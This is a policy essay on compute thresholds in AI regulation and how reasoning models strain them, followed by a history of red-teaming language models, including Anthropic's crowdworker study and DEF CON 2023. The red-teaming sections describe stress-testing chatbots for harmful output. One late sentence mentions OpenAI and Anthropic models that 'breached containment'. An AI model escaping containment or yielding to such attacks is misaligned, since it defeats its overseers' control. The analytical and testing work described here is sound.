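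The Commission's reason is understandable, but it concerns how models rank against each other and leaves open how dangerous they are. The Act likewise ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis from soon after the deal, traces the approach to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues and asks whether "high-impact" means the same as the paper's "sufficiently dangerous". If it does, the analysis finds no explanation for why the Act's threshold is ten times lower than the paper's. It also notes that most of the risks OpenAI had listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller models.

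The choice of threshold determined how many companies would be regulated. A threshold of 10²⁵ covered about two models, while 10²⁴ would have covered ten. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, called 10²⁵ "too high" in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), two days after the deal. He wanted 10²⁴ so that the stricter duties would reach GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which were already in wide use and, in his view, already showed safety and security risks. He argued that fixing a flaw once in the underlying model is cheaper than fixing it a thousand times in the products built on it.

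Hacker used cost estimates from The Future Society, which also wanted binding rules from 10²⁴. The group calculated that even the Parliament's strict version of the rules would cost a developer at that level about 1.3% of its investment in the model, or roughly €0.8 million. Hacker concluded that everyone, including the European start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha, could afford this. But the percentage is small because the assumed investment is large, at €61 million, and about two-thirds of that is a wage bill modelled on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. A company with a smaller payroll would face the same €0.8 million cost on a much smaller investment. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, that sum would exceed the cost of the chips for the final training run. The estimate is still good evidence that large developers could easily pay, but much weaker evidence that small ones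 could.

The German AI association KIBV (2023) opposed compute as a measure of risk because models were becoming smaller and needed less hardware. It also complained that many of the Act's other criteria were too vague for a company to plan around. The Act has those criteria because crossing the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for example because very many businesses use it, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends.

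### The case against thresholds

In July 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research arm, published the fullest critique of compute thresholds. She had been a listed author of the white paper that suggested 10²⁶. Her essay concluded that the thresholds in their existing form were "shortsighted" and would probably not reduce risk.

Hooker argues that the numbers have no scientific basis. Larger models do produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but researchers found those effects in models trained with far less than 10²⁵ operations, so the effects can't explain where the thresholds were set. Because the thresholds covered so few of the models then in use, Hooker infers that governments were guarding against risks they expected from future models, and asks them to specify those risks. Without that information, nobody can judge whether a threshold is in the right place.

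Hooker also argues that a regulator who wants to set a threshold where danger starts must know how particular abilities grow with compute, but scaling laws predict test loss. These predictions are often based on fewer than 100 models, and they are least reliable when researchers extend them several powers of ten, as a policymaker would need to. Hooker grants that some abilities are more predictable than others. Skill at writing code, for example, has followed a fairly predictable curve across ten powers of ten, while other skills have been erratic.

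The essay also gives examples of small models overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among those with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, an older model with 180 billion. These examples compare parameters, not training compute, and a small model trained on a great deal of text can use much more compute than its size suggests. They are good evidence that a given level of ability takes fewer resources to reach every year, but weaker evidence that compute is a poor guide to ability among models of the same generation, which is the comparison a threshold depends on.

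Most of the complaints about measurement are hard to answer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) confirms that the American order, unlike the AI Act, never specified whether fine-tuning counts towards the total. Neither law settles how to treat a mixture of experts, a design that sends each input to only some parts of a larger model. A developer could count every part or only the active ones, and Hooker would count them all. It is also unclear how to treat a product that chains several modest models together, or a model that uses tools and works with other models. Compute totals also don't reflect safety work, so two models with the same total get the same treatment even if only one has been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

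The order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. A developer could therefore keep such data just under half of the total and face the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. At least one model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded the lower threshold about sixfold, and Hooker saw no sign that such models posed a clearly different risk from earlier ones. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense in biology. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, their abilities depend more on the quality of the data, and few studies have looked for scaling laws in the field.

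Hooker also rejects fixed thresholds. They work for something stable, such as a baby's birth weight, but the distribution of compute across models is very uneven and shifts every year. The essay recommends an index that combines compute with tests of the abilities that worry governments, and extra scrutiny for the top 5% to 10% of each year's models. Governments already use relative thresholds elsewhere, such as the EU's at-risk-of-poverty line of 60% of median income, which rises with wages.

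Hooker would keep compute in that index and credits it with several advantages. The number of operations in a training run does not change with the hardware, cloud companies could estimate it, and scaling has been the most dependable way to improve models. Hooker also expects the largest systems to keep growing for a while.

### The defence: a cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler posted the first version of their paper in May 2024. In a revised version, they reply that Hooker's essay raises relevant problems but misjudges what thresholds are for and describes the existing laws inaccurately.

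They concede nearly all the scientific objections. They call training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk" and cite the essay in support. They also admit that there is no standard method for measuring it and that its relation to risk could weaken or disappear if developers turn to other kinds of training. They argue that the exact method of measurement hardly matters because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That is a good argument for a model far above the threshold but a poor one for a model close to it, where the counting rules decide the outcome and the developer has the most to gain from bending them.

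A crude measure can still serve as a first filter, they argue, if the duties it triggers are no more burdensome than its accuracy justifies. Crossing a compute threshold should oblige a developer to notify the government, test the model and perhaps take a few precautions that it can later drop. More burdensome safeguards should depend on the test results. Regulators in other fields also use simple first filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it studies the ecological danger in detail, and the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with 45 million monthly users.

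Compute has advantages as a threshold that better proxies lack. Developers plan large training runs carefully and know the total compute before they start, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. A developer could train a model to score badly on a test while keeping the ability, but cutting compute to stay under a threshold normally produces a weaker model. Heim and Koessler considered "effective compute", which corrects for better algorithms, but decided against it for now because researchers don't agree how to measure it and the figures could expose trade secrets. Parameter counts are easy to check, but developers can easily reduce them after training without the model losing much ability.

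Supporters of compute thresholds also claim that outsiders can verify compute, because cloud companies can see how much a customer uses without seeing the model. Such checks were possible but not standard practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the order nor the AI Act provided an independent technical way to check the totals developers report or to confirm that they reported every run.

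Whether the filter argument answers Hooker depends on what a developer must do after crossing the threshold. The American order mostly required developers to report information, so a rough threshold was defensible even without proof that danger starts at 10²⁶. The AI Act requires a developer above 10²⁵ to reduce systemic risks and secure its model, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that these duties may seem to go beyond what a compute threshold should trigger. They hoped the code of practice would use evaluations to sort the models above the threshold, so that only the riskier ones needed heavy safeguards. Hooker's demand for a justification therefore has more force against the European number than the American one, even though the Commission at least gave a reason for its number.

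The two sides also differ on how the threshold should move. Under a percentile rule, developers learn whether they are in the top 5% or 10% only after the year's models are out and tested, so the rule can't impose duties before or during training. The essay doesn't address this drawback. The rule would also cover a similar share of models each year, whether none were dangerous or many were. Heim and Koessler mention a moving threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, which a developer could check in advance. They would also accept a fixed number if officials keep it up to date.

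A compute threshold is hard to keep up to date because there are good reasons both to lower it and to raise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since models below it become more capable. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, since they bring more small companies within its reach, and so is any evidence that the models above it are harmless. Heim and Koessler expected the relation between compute and risk to change gradually. Reasoning models, which do much of their computing after training, soon weakened that assumption.

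Even without such a change, the numbers would soon be out of date. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year, it increases tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold set to match the largest run would then be only a tenth of it. Heim and Koessler wanted officials to check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needed changing, and their defence of fixed numbers assumes that these checks happen.

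## Compute thresholds since reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

The technical facts behind compute thresholds changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers train it to do this in post-training, through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks which attempts reached the right result, and training reinforces the successful ones. Each attempt can run to thousands of words, so reasoning models need a lot of compute after pre-training, both for these attempts and for answering users' questions.

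AI models' abilities have grown faster since then. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, combines scores on many tests into one capabilities index. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since o1, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in this way.

### The 1% estimate

In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning used about 1% of pre-training compute, and at most 14%, which supported their advice to leave post-training out of the total. The estimate was fair for its time, since Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the same ratio, about 100 to 1, for most language models before reasoning methods arrived.

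Epoch AI says the ratio changed because, with the new methods, tripling post-training compute helped a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and at first cost about a hundredth as much. It estimates, from limited data, that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Post-training spending rises from 1% of pre-training spending to 10%, and total spending falls by almost nine-tenths.

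Developers then used much more compute for post-training. According to The Decoder, OpenAI used ten times as much compute on reasoning training for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier. OpenAI gave no absolute figures, so Epoch AI looked at DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with similar test results to o1, whose reasoning training reportedly took about 6 × 10²³ operations. If o1 took a similar amount, o3's reasoning training would have taken about 6 × 10²⁴, more than half of the European threshold.

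One estimate that Epoch AI cites has reasoning training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and any further growth would require a bigger total budget. According to Digital Applied, Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, has already spent more compute on post-training its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training the base model, a ratio at least seven times the 2024 maximum.

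The analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all use the same base model, GPT-4o, which Epoch AI roughly estimates took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A regulator using the older method of counting only pre-training would have recorded about the same figure for all of them, even though the models improved a great deal over some 18 months.

The 1% figure is therefore out of date, and so is the advice to count only pre-training. The AI Act's rule, which counts every stage, has held up better. But Heim and Koessler's practical objection still applies, because one company often post-trains another's model. Cursor discloses that Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. To calculate the total, Cursor would need a reliable compute figure from Moonshot.

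GPT-5 also weakened the assumption that, among models of the same generation, those trained with more compute are more capable. Hooker's 2024 examples had left that assumption largely untouched. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, yet it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, while the very largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be a brief exception, since OpenAI would eventually apply the new methods to a bigger model.

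### Compute spent on each answer

These totals exclude the compute a model uses when it answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European, American and British regimes and found that none attached any duty to inference.

Inference compute can replace training compute up to a point, because a model can work longer on a problem or try it many times and keep the best attempt. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length. The reasoning model would fall below both the American and the European thresholds.

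People disagree about how much this matters in the long run. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning mostly teaches models to make good use of longer answers, so each question needs extra computing to get the improvement. He estimates that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute achieves only about as much as a hundredfold increase in inference. Epoch AI accepts part of this argument but estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, depending on the level. It also says that Ord's comparison rests on little data.

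The dispute matters to regulators because it affects who will have the strongest AI abilities. If Ord is right, top performance will stay expensive, and the few companies and customers that can pay for it will be easy to find. If Epoch AI is right, top performance will be expensive only briefly before almost anyone can get it. In either case, total training compute is a poor guide to who has these abilities.

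California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have regulated next-generation models. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a sceptic's essay from that autumn, argues that o1-preview and o1-mini would probably have fallen outside the bill's definition of such models, and that the bill was therefore going out of date before it could become law.

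### Old abilities for less training

The oldest objection to a fixed threshold, that training gets cheaper, has grown stronger. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold in three years, so a new model trained with about 4 × 10²³ operations would match one that took 10²⁵. Training it would take about 20 weeks on 100 of the A100 chips used in the earlier arithmetic. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler used, the cost would fall from about $7 million to $260,000. If rents also tracked chip performance per dollar, which has grown 49% a year since 2023 according to Epoch AI, the cost would be nearer $80,000.

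The threefold figure is an assumption, but several techniques do reduce the computation needed. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, describes this as a way to get powerful abilities with a fraction of the operations. It also cites Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as much text.

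Distillation also makes it unclear which compute to count. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train the large model that generated its training data. The AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, but it doesn't specify whether a developer must also include the compute used to train the model that generated the data.

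In the worked example, a regulator who wants to keep covering the same abilities would need to lower the threshold from 10²⁵ to about 4 × 10²³ after three years. Covering the same handful of leading models would instead require raising it to 1.25 × 10²⁷, because the largest runs have grown fivefold a year, or 125-fold over three years. The two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

Whether a compute threshold should rise with the most advanced models or fall as the same abilities take less compute depends on what the threshold is for. The abilities of 2023's best models may have turned out to be tolerable, in which case there is no need to lower the threshold to cover smaller models that match them. But if those abilities were dangerous, they still are, and developers can now reach them with much less compute. The AI Act doesn't settle this, since it defines high-impact capabilities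 by comparison with the most advanced models, yet justifies the duties by the harm such models might do.

### How many models cross the thresholds

EU negotiators chose a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which covered about two models at the time. Epoch AI's list, with entries up to about mid-2025, has 33 models from 12 developers above the threshold, and another 22 that might be above it.

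The list also shows how little outsiders can check. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and calls ten speculative. For many models it estimates training compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch AI tried it on Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model whose training compute is known to be 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use when answering.

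In spring 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. The forecast starts from the AI industry's total compute, which Kumar and Manning expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of a detailed industry analysis (3.4-fold, with three-quarters of the weight) and the historical growth in training compute (6.3-fold). They assign 40% of the total to training models for release, falling to 30% in 2027 and 2028, and divide this share among models of different sizes using the pattern in Epoch AI's data from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

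Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first estimates the compute of the largest training run from projected spending, chip prices and training time. It then assumes that the number of models will grow and that their compute will be distributed below the largest run's as it has been in the past.

| Date | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
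| Late 2023 | About 2 | 0 | The Future Society |
| End of 2024 | About 20 | 0 | *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2027, forecast | Not given | About 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028, forecast | 165 (90% range: 103 to 306) | 81 (90% range: 45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning |
| 2030, forecast | Not given | 235 (scenarios: 61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

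Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones, so the true counts may be higher. Kumar and Manning fitted their pattern to years before reasoning models, when developers used nearly all training compute for pre-training. Epoch AI counts a base model and all models post-trained from it as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, even though post-training has produced much of the recent progress.

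The number of regulated models will also differ from these counts. Kumar and Manning note that the AI Act doesn't reach models that nobody offers in Europe, and that its treatment of image and video generators is unclear. Companies that modify other companies' models could raise the number. Even so, a threshold that covers well over a hundred models is a different kind of rule from one that covers two, and an authority that planned for the first few would be badly short of staff.

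### The European threshold stays put

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law without a new legislative procedure. It published guidelines for developers on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) describes them as partly a response to companies' complaints about the burden.

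The guidelines kept the figure but responded to the growth of post-training. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Ordinary fine-tuning, at 1% of the original compute, falls far below that threshold, but post-training on the scale of Composer 1.5 would exceed it.

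Pressure to raise the threshold was already building. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local companies. Mistral, the company France had hoped to protect in 2023, had since crossed it. Epoch AI roughly estimates 1.1 × 10²⁵ for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for its successor, so both models would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warnings about advanced AI, also supported revising the threshold, together with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption of risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises a proposal by Erben and colleagues, who recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically.

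Epoch AI's median forecast puts about 30 models above 10²⁶ at the start of 2027, the same number that were above 10²⁵ in April 2025. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore have delayed reaching that number by less than two years, which is a better argument for the periodic review than for the new threshold.

The Commission planned to brief national governments in September 2025. In February 2026 it made the threshold review a priority for the year but gave lower priority to the criteria for identifying systemic risk by other means, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although governments and experts had asked it to and tens of further models were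 about to cross it. The Commission gained its power to fine developers in August, and in September Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force.

While the delay lasts, developers of harmless models that cross the threshold still take on the Act's heavier duties. Meanwhile, the officials have turned their attention to other evidence. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026) lists the panel's first areas of work as evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, but not the compute threshold. The panel had also helped to draft questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment.

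### American rules add money to compute

The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations remained in use after the order that introduced it was revoked. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which set export rules for advanced chips and requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, before most of its requirements applied. State legislators kept the threshold and added criteria based on cost or revenue.

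| Rule | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI | Bans some deals above 10²⁵, or 10²⁴ for mainly biological data; requires notice of others above 10²³ | In effect since January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Framework | Above 10²⁶ | Rescinded in 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Above 10²⁶ and more than $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶; heavier duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | In effect since January 2026 |
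| New York RAISE Act, as signed | Above 10²⁶ and more than $100 million of compute, or distilled from such a model | Amended in March 2026 to use $500 million of revenue |

Legislators tried several definitions in SB 1047 as they struggled with the same problem as the Commission. A May 2024 version covered any model that could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 10²⁶ model of 2024. It would have kept covering models with those abilities as they became cheaper to train, but developers would have had to predict test scores before training. The final version added the $100 million condition, which raises the effective threshold as chips get cheaper, because the same money buys more compute. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, a 10²⁶ run cost about $70 million, so the $100 million condition would have been the stricter one from the start.

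After the veto, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised that lawmakers should be able to revise thresholds and, if necessary, replace the metric itself. The report's own examples support this advice. Of the eight models it named as noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025, four (Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo S) don't appear among the 33 models that Epoch AI puts above 10²⁵, and only one of the eight, xAI's Grok-3, has an estimate above 10²⁶.

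California adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ operations anyway, in SB 53, three months after that advice. The statute counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to assess by 1 January 2027 whether the definition still fits the technology. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, called the figure "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn.

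A revenue test spares small companies directly, whereas a compute threshold spares fewer of them as training gets cheaper. But under a revenue test, a young company with rich investors and few customers can train a model above 10²⁶ operations and still avoid the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. California's legislators acknowledged in the statute's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

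### Other triggers

The most direct fix is to keep compute thresholds but change which compute counts toward them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* groups the gaps into four kinds: fine-tuning, reuse of existing models, expansion of existing models and heavy inference. The American order never settled whether fine-tuning counted, and the paper proposed counting it once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, roughly the point at which experiments showed a measurable gain in general performance. That threshold seemed high when fine-tuning normally used 1%. Epoch AI's 2025 example comes close to it at 10%, and Composer 1.5 far exceeds it.

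A moving threshold would deal with the growing number of models. Kumar and Manning calculate that one set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But reasoning models make such a threshold less dependable. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, from February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which would have put the threshold at 4.6 × 10²⁵. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the same month and which Bommasani and colleagues counted among the frontier models, is estimated at about 3.4 × 10²⁵. Given the error in such estimates, it might have been on either side of the threshold.

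Another option is to regulate the company instead of the individual models that cross a threshold. The revenue tests in California and New York partly do this by determining which developers have the most obligations. Research spending would be a closer measure of what a company can build, and a company can't lower it by moving work from pre-training to post-training. According to Epoch AI, final training runs account for only a minority of a developer's research compute. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, while the training compute of its flagship models both rose and fell over the same period.

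The measure is weaker for companies that follow the leaders. In theory, they can skip many of the leaders' experiments and reach similar abilities on a smaller budget. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts of two Chinese developers and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai.

Some rules don't use compute at all. Colorado's 2024 law covers AI systems of any size that make important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. The federal testing scheme of June 2026 covers models based on their measured hacking ability. This kind of test measures the risk directly, but developers can't know before training whether the rules will apply.

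Inference compute is the hardest quantity to use as a trigger. A developer knows its training total before release, but each customer decides how long a model works on a question, which can be anywhere from a second to all night. Proposals therefore concentrate on monitoring and control by the companies that run models. Ansari examined 20 such mechanisms, including identity checks on customers and verification of which model a provider is running, and found that 15 are already supported by commercial technology. The mechanisms work against ordinary users when the provider cooperates, but none was adequate against a state that runs the models itself. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring training runs. Most of these controls depend on a company managing access to the model, so they are much less effective when people run an open-weight model on their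 own hardware.

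## Red-teaming, 2022 to 2026: from security practice to legal duty

The rules of 2023 used compute thresholds to select models for closer scrutiny, which mostly meant red-teaming. The practice comes from the armed forces. By the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" for the people who played the Soviet Union in its planning, against a blue team that played the United States (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). Computer security later borrowed the idea. A company asks skilled people to attack its systems as a particular enemy would, to learn which defences fail.

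A red team testing a network usually imitates an intruder with a clear aim, such as copying a customer database, so everyone can agree afterwards whether it succeeded. AI companies adopted the term for a different activity. The day after Biden signed his executive order, Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023) noted that in AI the term had grown to cover any programme in which users try prompts to see which ones produce bad output. Michigan Public (2023) reported that contestants at a hacking convention that summer attacked chatbots with words instead of code. Anyone who can type can do this kind of testing, but the testers often have no particular attacker in mind and may disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

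### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic ran the best-documented early exercise. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues hired 324 American crowdworkers to chat with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly" (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five of them.

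The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, each in four versions. The first version had almost no safety measures, the second had examples of good behaviour in its prompt, the third generated 16 replies and showed only the two that an automated scorer rated least harmful, and the fourth was trained on human feedback. By the automated score, the models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions showed no such trend. The version that filtered its replies was the hardest to attack at every size, though often because it gave evasive replies.

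After each conversation, workers rated from 0 to 4 how well they had got the assistant to say something bad, and by their own ratings about 35% of attacks succeeded. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined. To check the ratings, three reviewers each read the same 1,000 transcripts. Agreement among the reviewers and the original workers was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Ganguli and colleagues call this "poor to fair agreement".

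Anthropic's 2022 paper "Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms" also describes gaps in its data. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some of them reused a template to get through more tasks. Some workers asked for bomb-making instructions, but Anthropic could not tell whether they knew enough chemistry to judge the answers. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained on code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found a successful type of attack that doesn't appear in the data.

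The 35% therefore describes what these workers tried and how they judged it. It isn't comparable to a percentage from another exercise, where different people attacked different models under another definition of success. Researchers still hadn't agreed on that definition in November 2026, when *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) returned to the question.

### DEF CON, August 2023

The best-known public exercise took place at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, with White House backing. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. They held over 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, including political misinformation, bias and computer security. Each participant had one session of up to about 50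 minutes.

*Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* shows that the judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or about 42%. But participants chose which conversations to submit, presumably the promising ones, and the accepted submissions made up less than 16% of all conversations. Neither figure measures how likely a model is to fail in use.

The organisers' findings are more useful than the percentages. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* summarises their report as finding that participants had trouble getting the chatbots to break their own rules but easily got them to state falsehoods. The report's executive summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), adds that the most successful attacks were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Ordinary users could therefore cause the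 same failures by accident, and an exercise open to the public is well placed to find them.

The data can't show which company's model was safest, because the organisers removed the companies' names and the systems weren't equivalent. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete products with extra filters.

On 29 August, before the organisers had finished their analysis, Mislove (2023) wrote for the White House science office, in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, that the event had shown external red-teaming to be an effective way to find new risks. The organisers' report came out the following year, some months after the executive order. It supports the more modest claim that large numbers of outsiders could quickly find flaws experts already knew about, such as chatbots making things up and repeating biases.

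*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, asks whether public exercises protect the public or use it as a resource, and who decides what counts as bad behaviour. DEF CON's 2024 event was more procedural and imitated a realistic evaluation. But *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that people still disagreed about how to do red-teaming and what it could achieve.

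### Three legal texts

Meanwhile, lawmakers and officials were writing the term "red-teaming" into rules. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) describes it as a "structured testing effort" that red teams "most often" carry out by adversarial methods. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out that, because of the words "most often", a test could count as red-teaming even if nobody attacked anything.

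NIST used nearly the same wording in July 2024 in its voluntary profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, which calls red-teaming "a structured testing exercise". The profile treats red-teaming as a form of public feedback, alongside surveys and field tests, and says the testers can be members of the public, experts, or AI models working with people. CISA, America's cybersecurity agency, defines the term much more narrowly in *AI Red Teaming*, as an evaluation by a third party. That would exclude the in-house teams that do much of the companies' red-teaming.

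European legislators preferred the term "adversarial testing" to "red-teaming". Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to conduct and document adversarial testing as part of evaluating those models. Annex XI, which lists the documents developers must keep, gives red-teaming as an example of such testing. Under Recital 114, in the preamble, developers should do this testing mainly before a model's release.

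| Question | Executive Order 14110 | NIST's profile | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Usually a dedicated red team; the company chooses it | The public, experts, a mixture, or people working with AI | Company staff or independent outsiders, "as appropriate" |
| For how long? | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Against which harms? | Any flaw; the first reports had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on events through tools, and self-copying | Twelve risks, from weapons information to copyright | Systemic risks |
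| Who learns the results? | The federal government | The organisation decides | EU authorities, in confidence |
| What follows a failure? | The company describes any measures it has taken | Results can inform the decision to release | The company must reduce the risk, but the Act sets no level |

Outsiders would have trouble telling a thorough test from a token one, because none of the three texts requires publication. Gary Marcus, who had asked the Senate for something like drug approval, correctly complained that under the order companies "only have to share results of internal testing", however bad the risks (Defense One, 2023).

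The AI Act requires "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but hardly any existed in 2024. The month the Act was published in the EU's Official Journal, NIST warned that existing pre-release tests might be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to real use.

### "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?"

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University put that question in the subtitle of their review. They studied six exercises that companies or organisers had described publicly: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's two on versions of Claude, and the one at DEF CON. They also sorted 104 research papers by risk and method of attack, and read the public comments NIST had collected on red-teaming.

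The six exercises had little in common beyond the name. Some teams did repeated rounds, while others did only one. Two exercises lasted six or seven months, but crowdworkers and convention visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. People with so little time tended to keep attacking where success came easily, so harder problems could go untested. Experts looked more deeply, but the companies had chosen them, which can also narrow the search.

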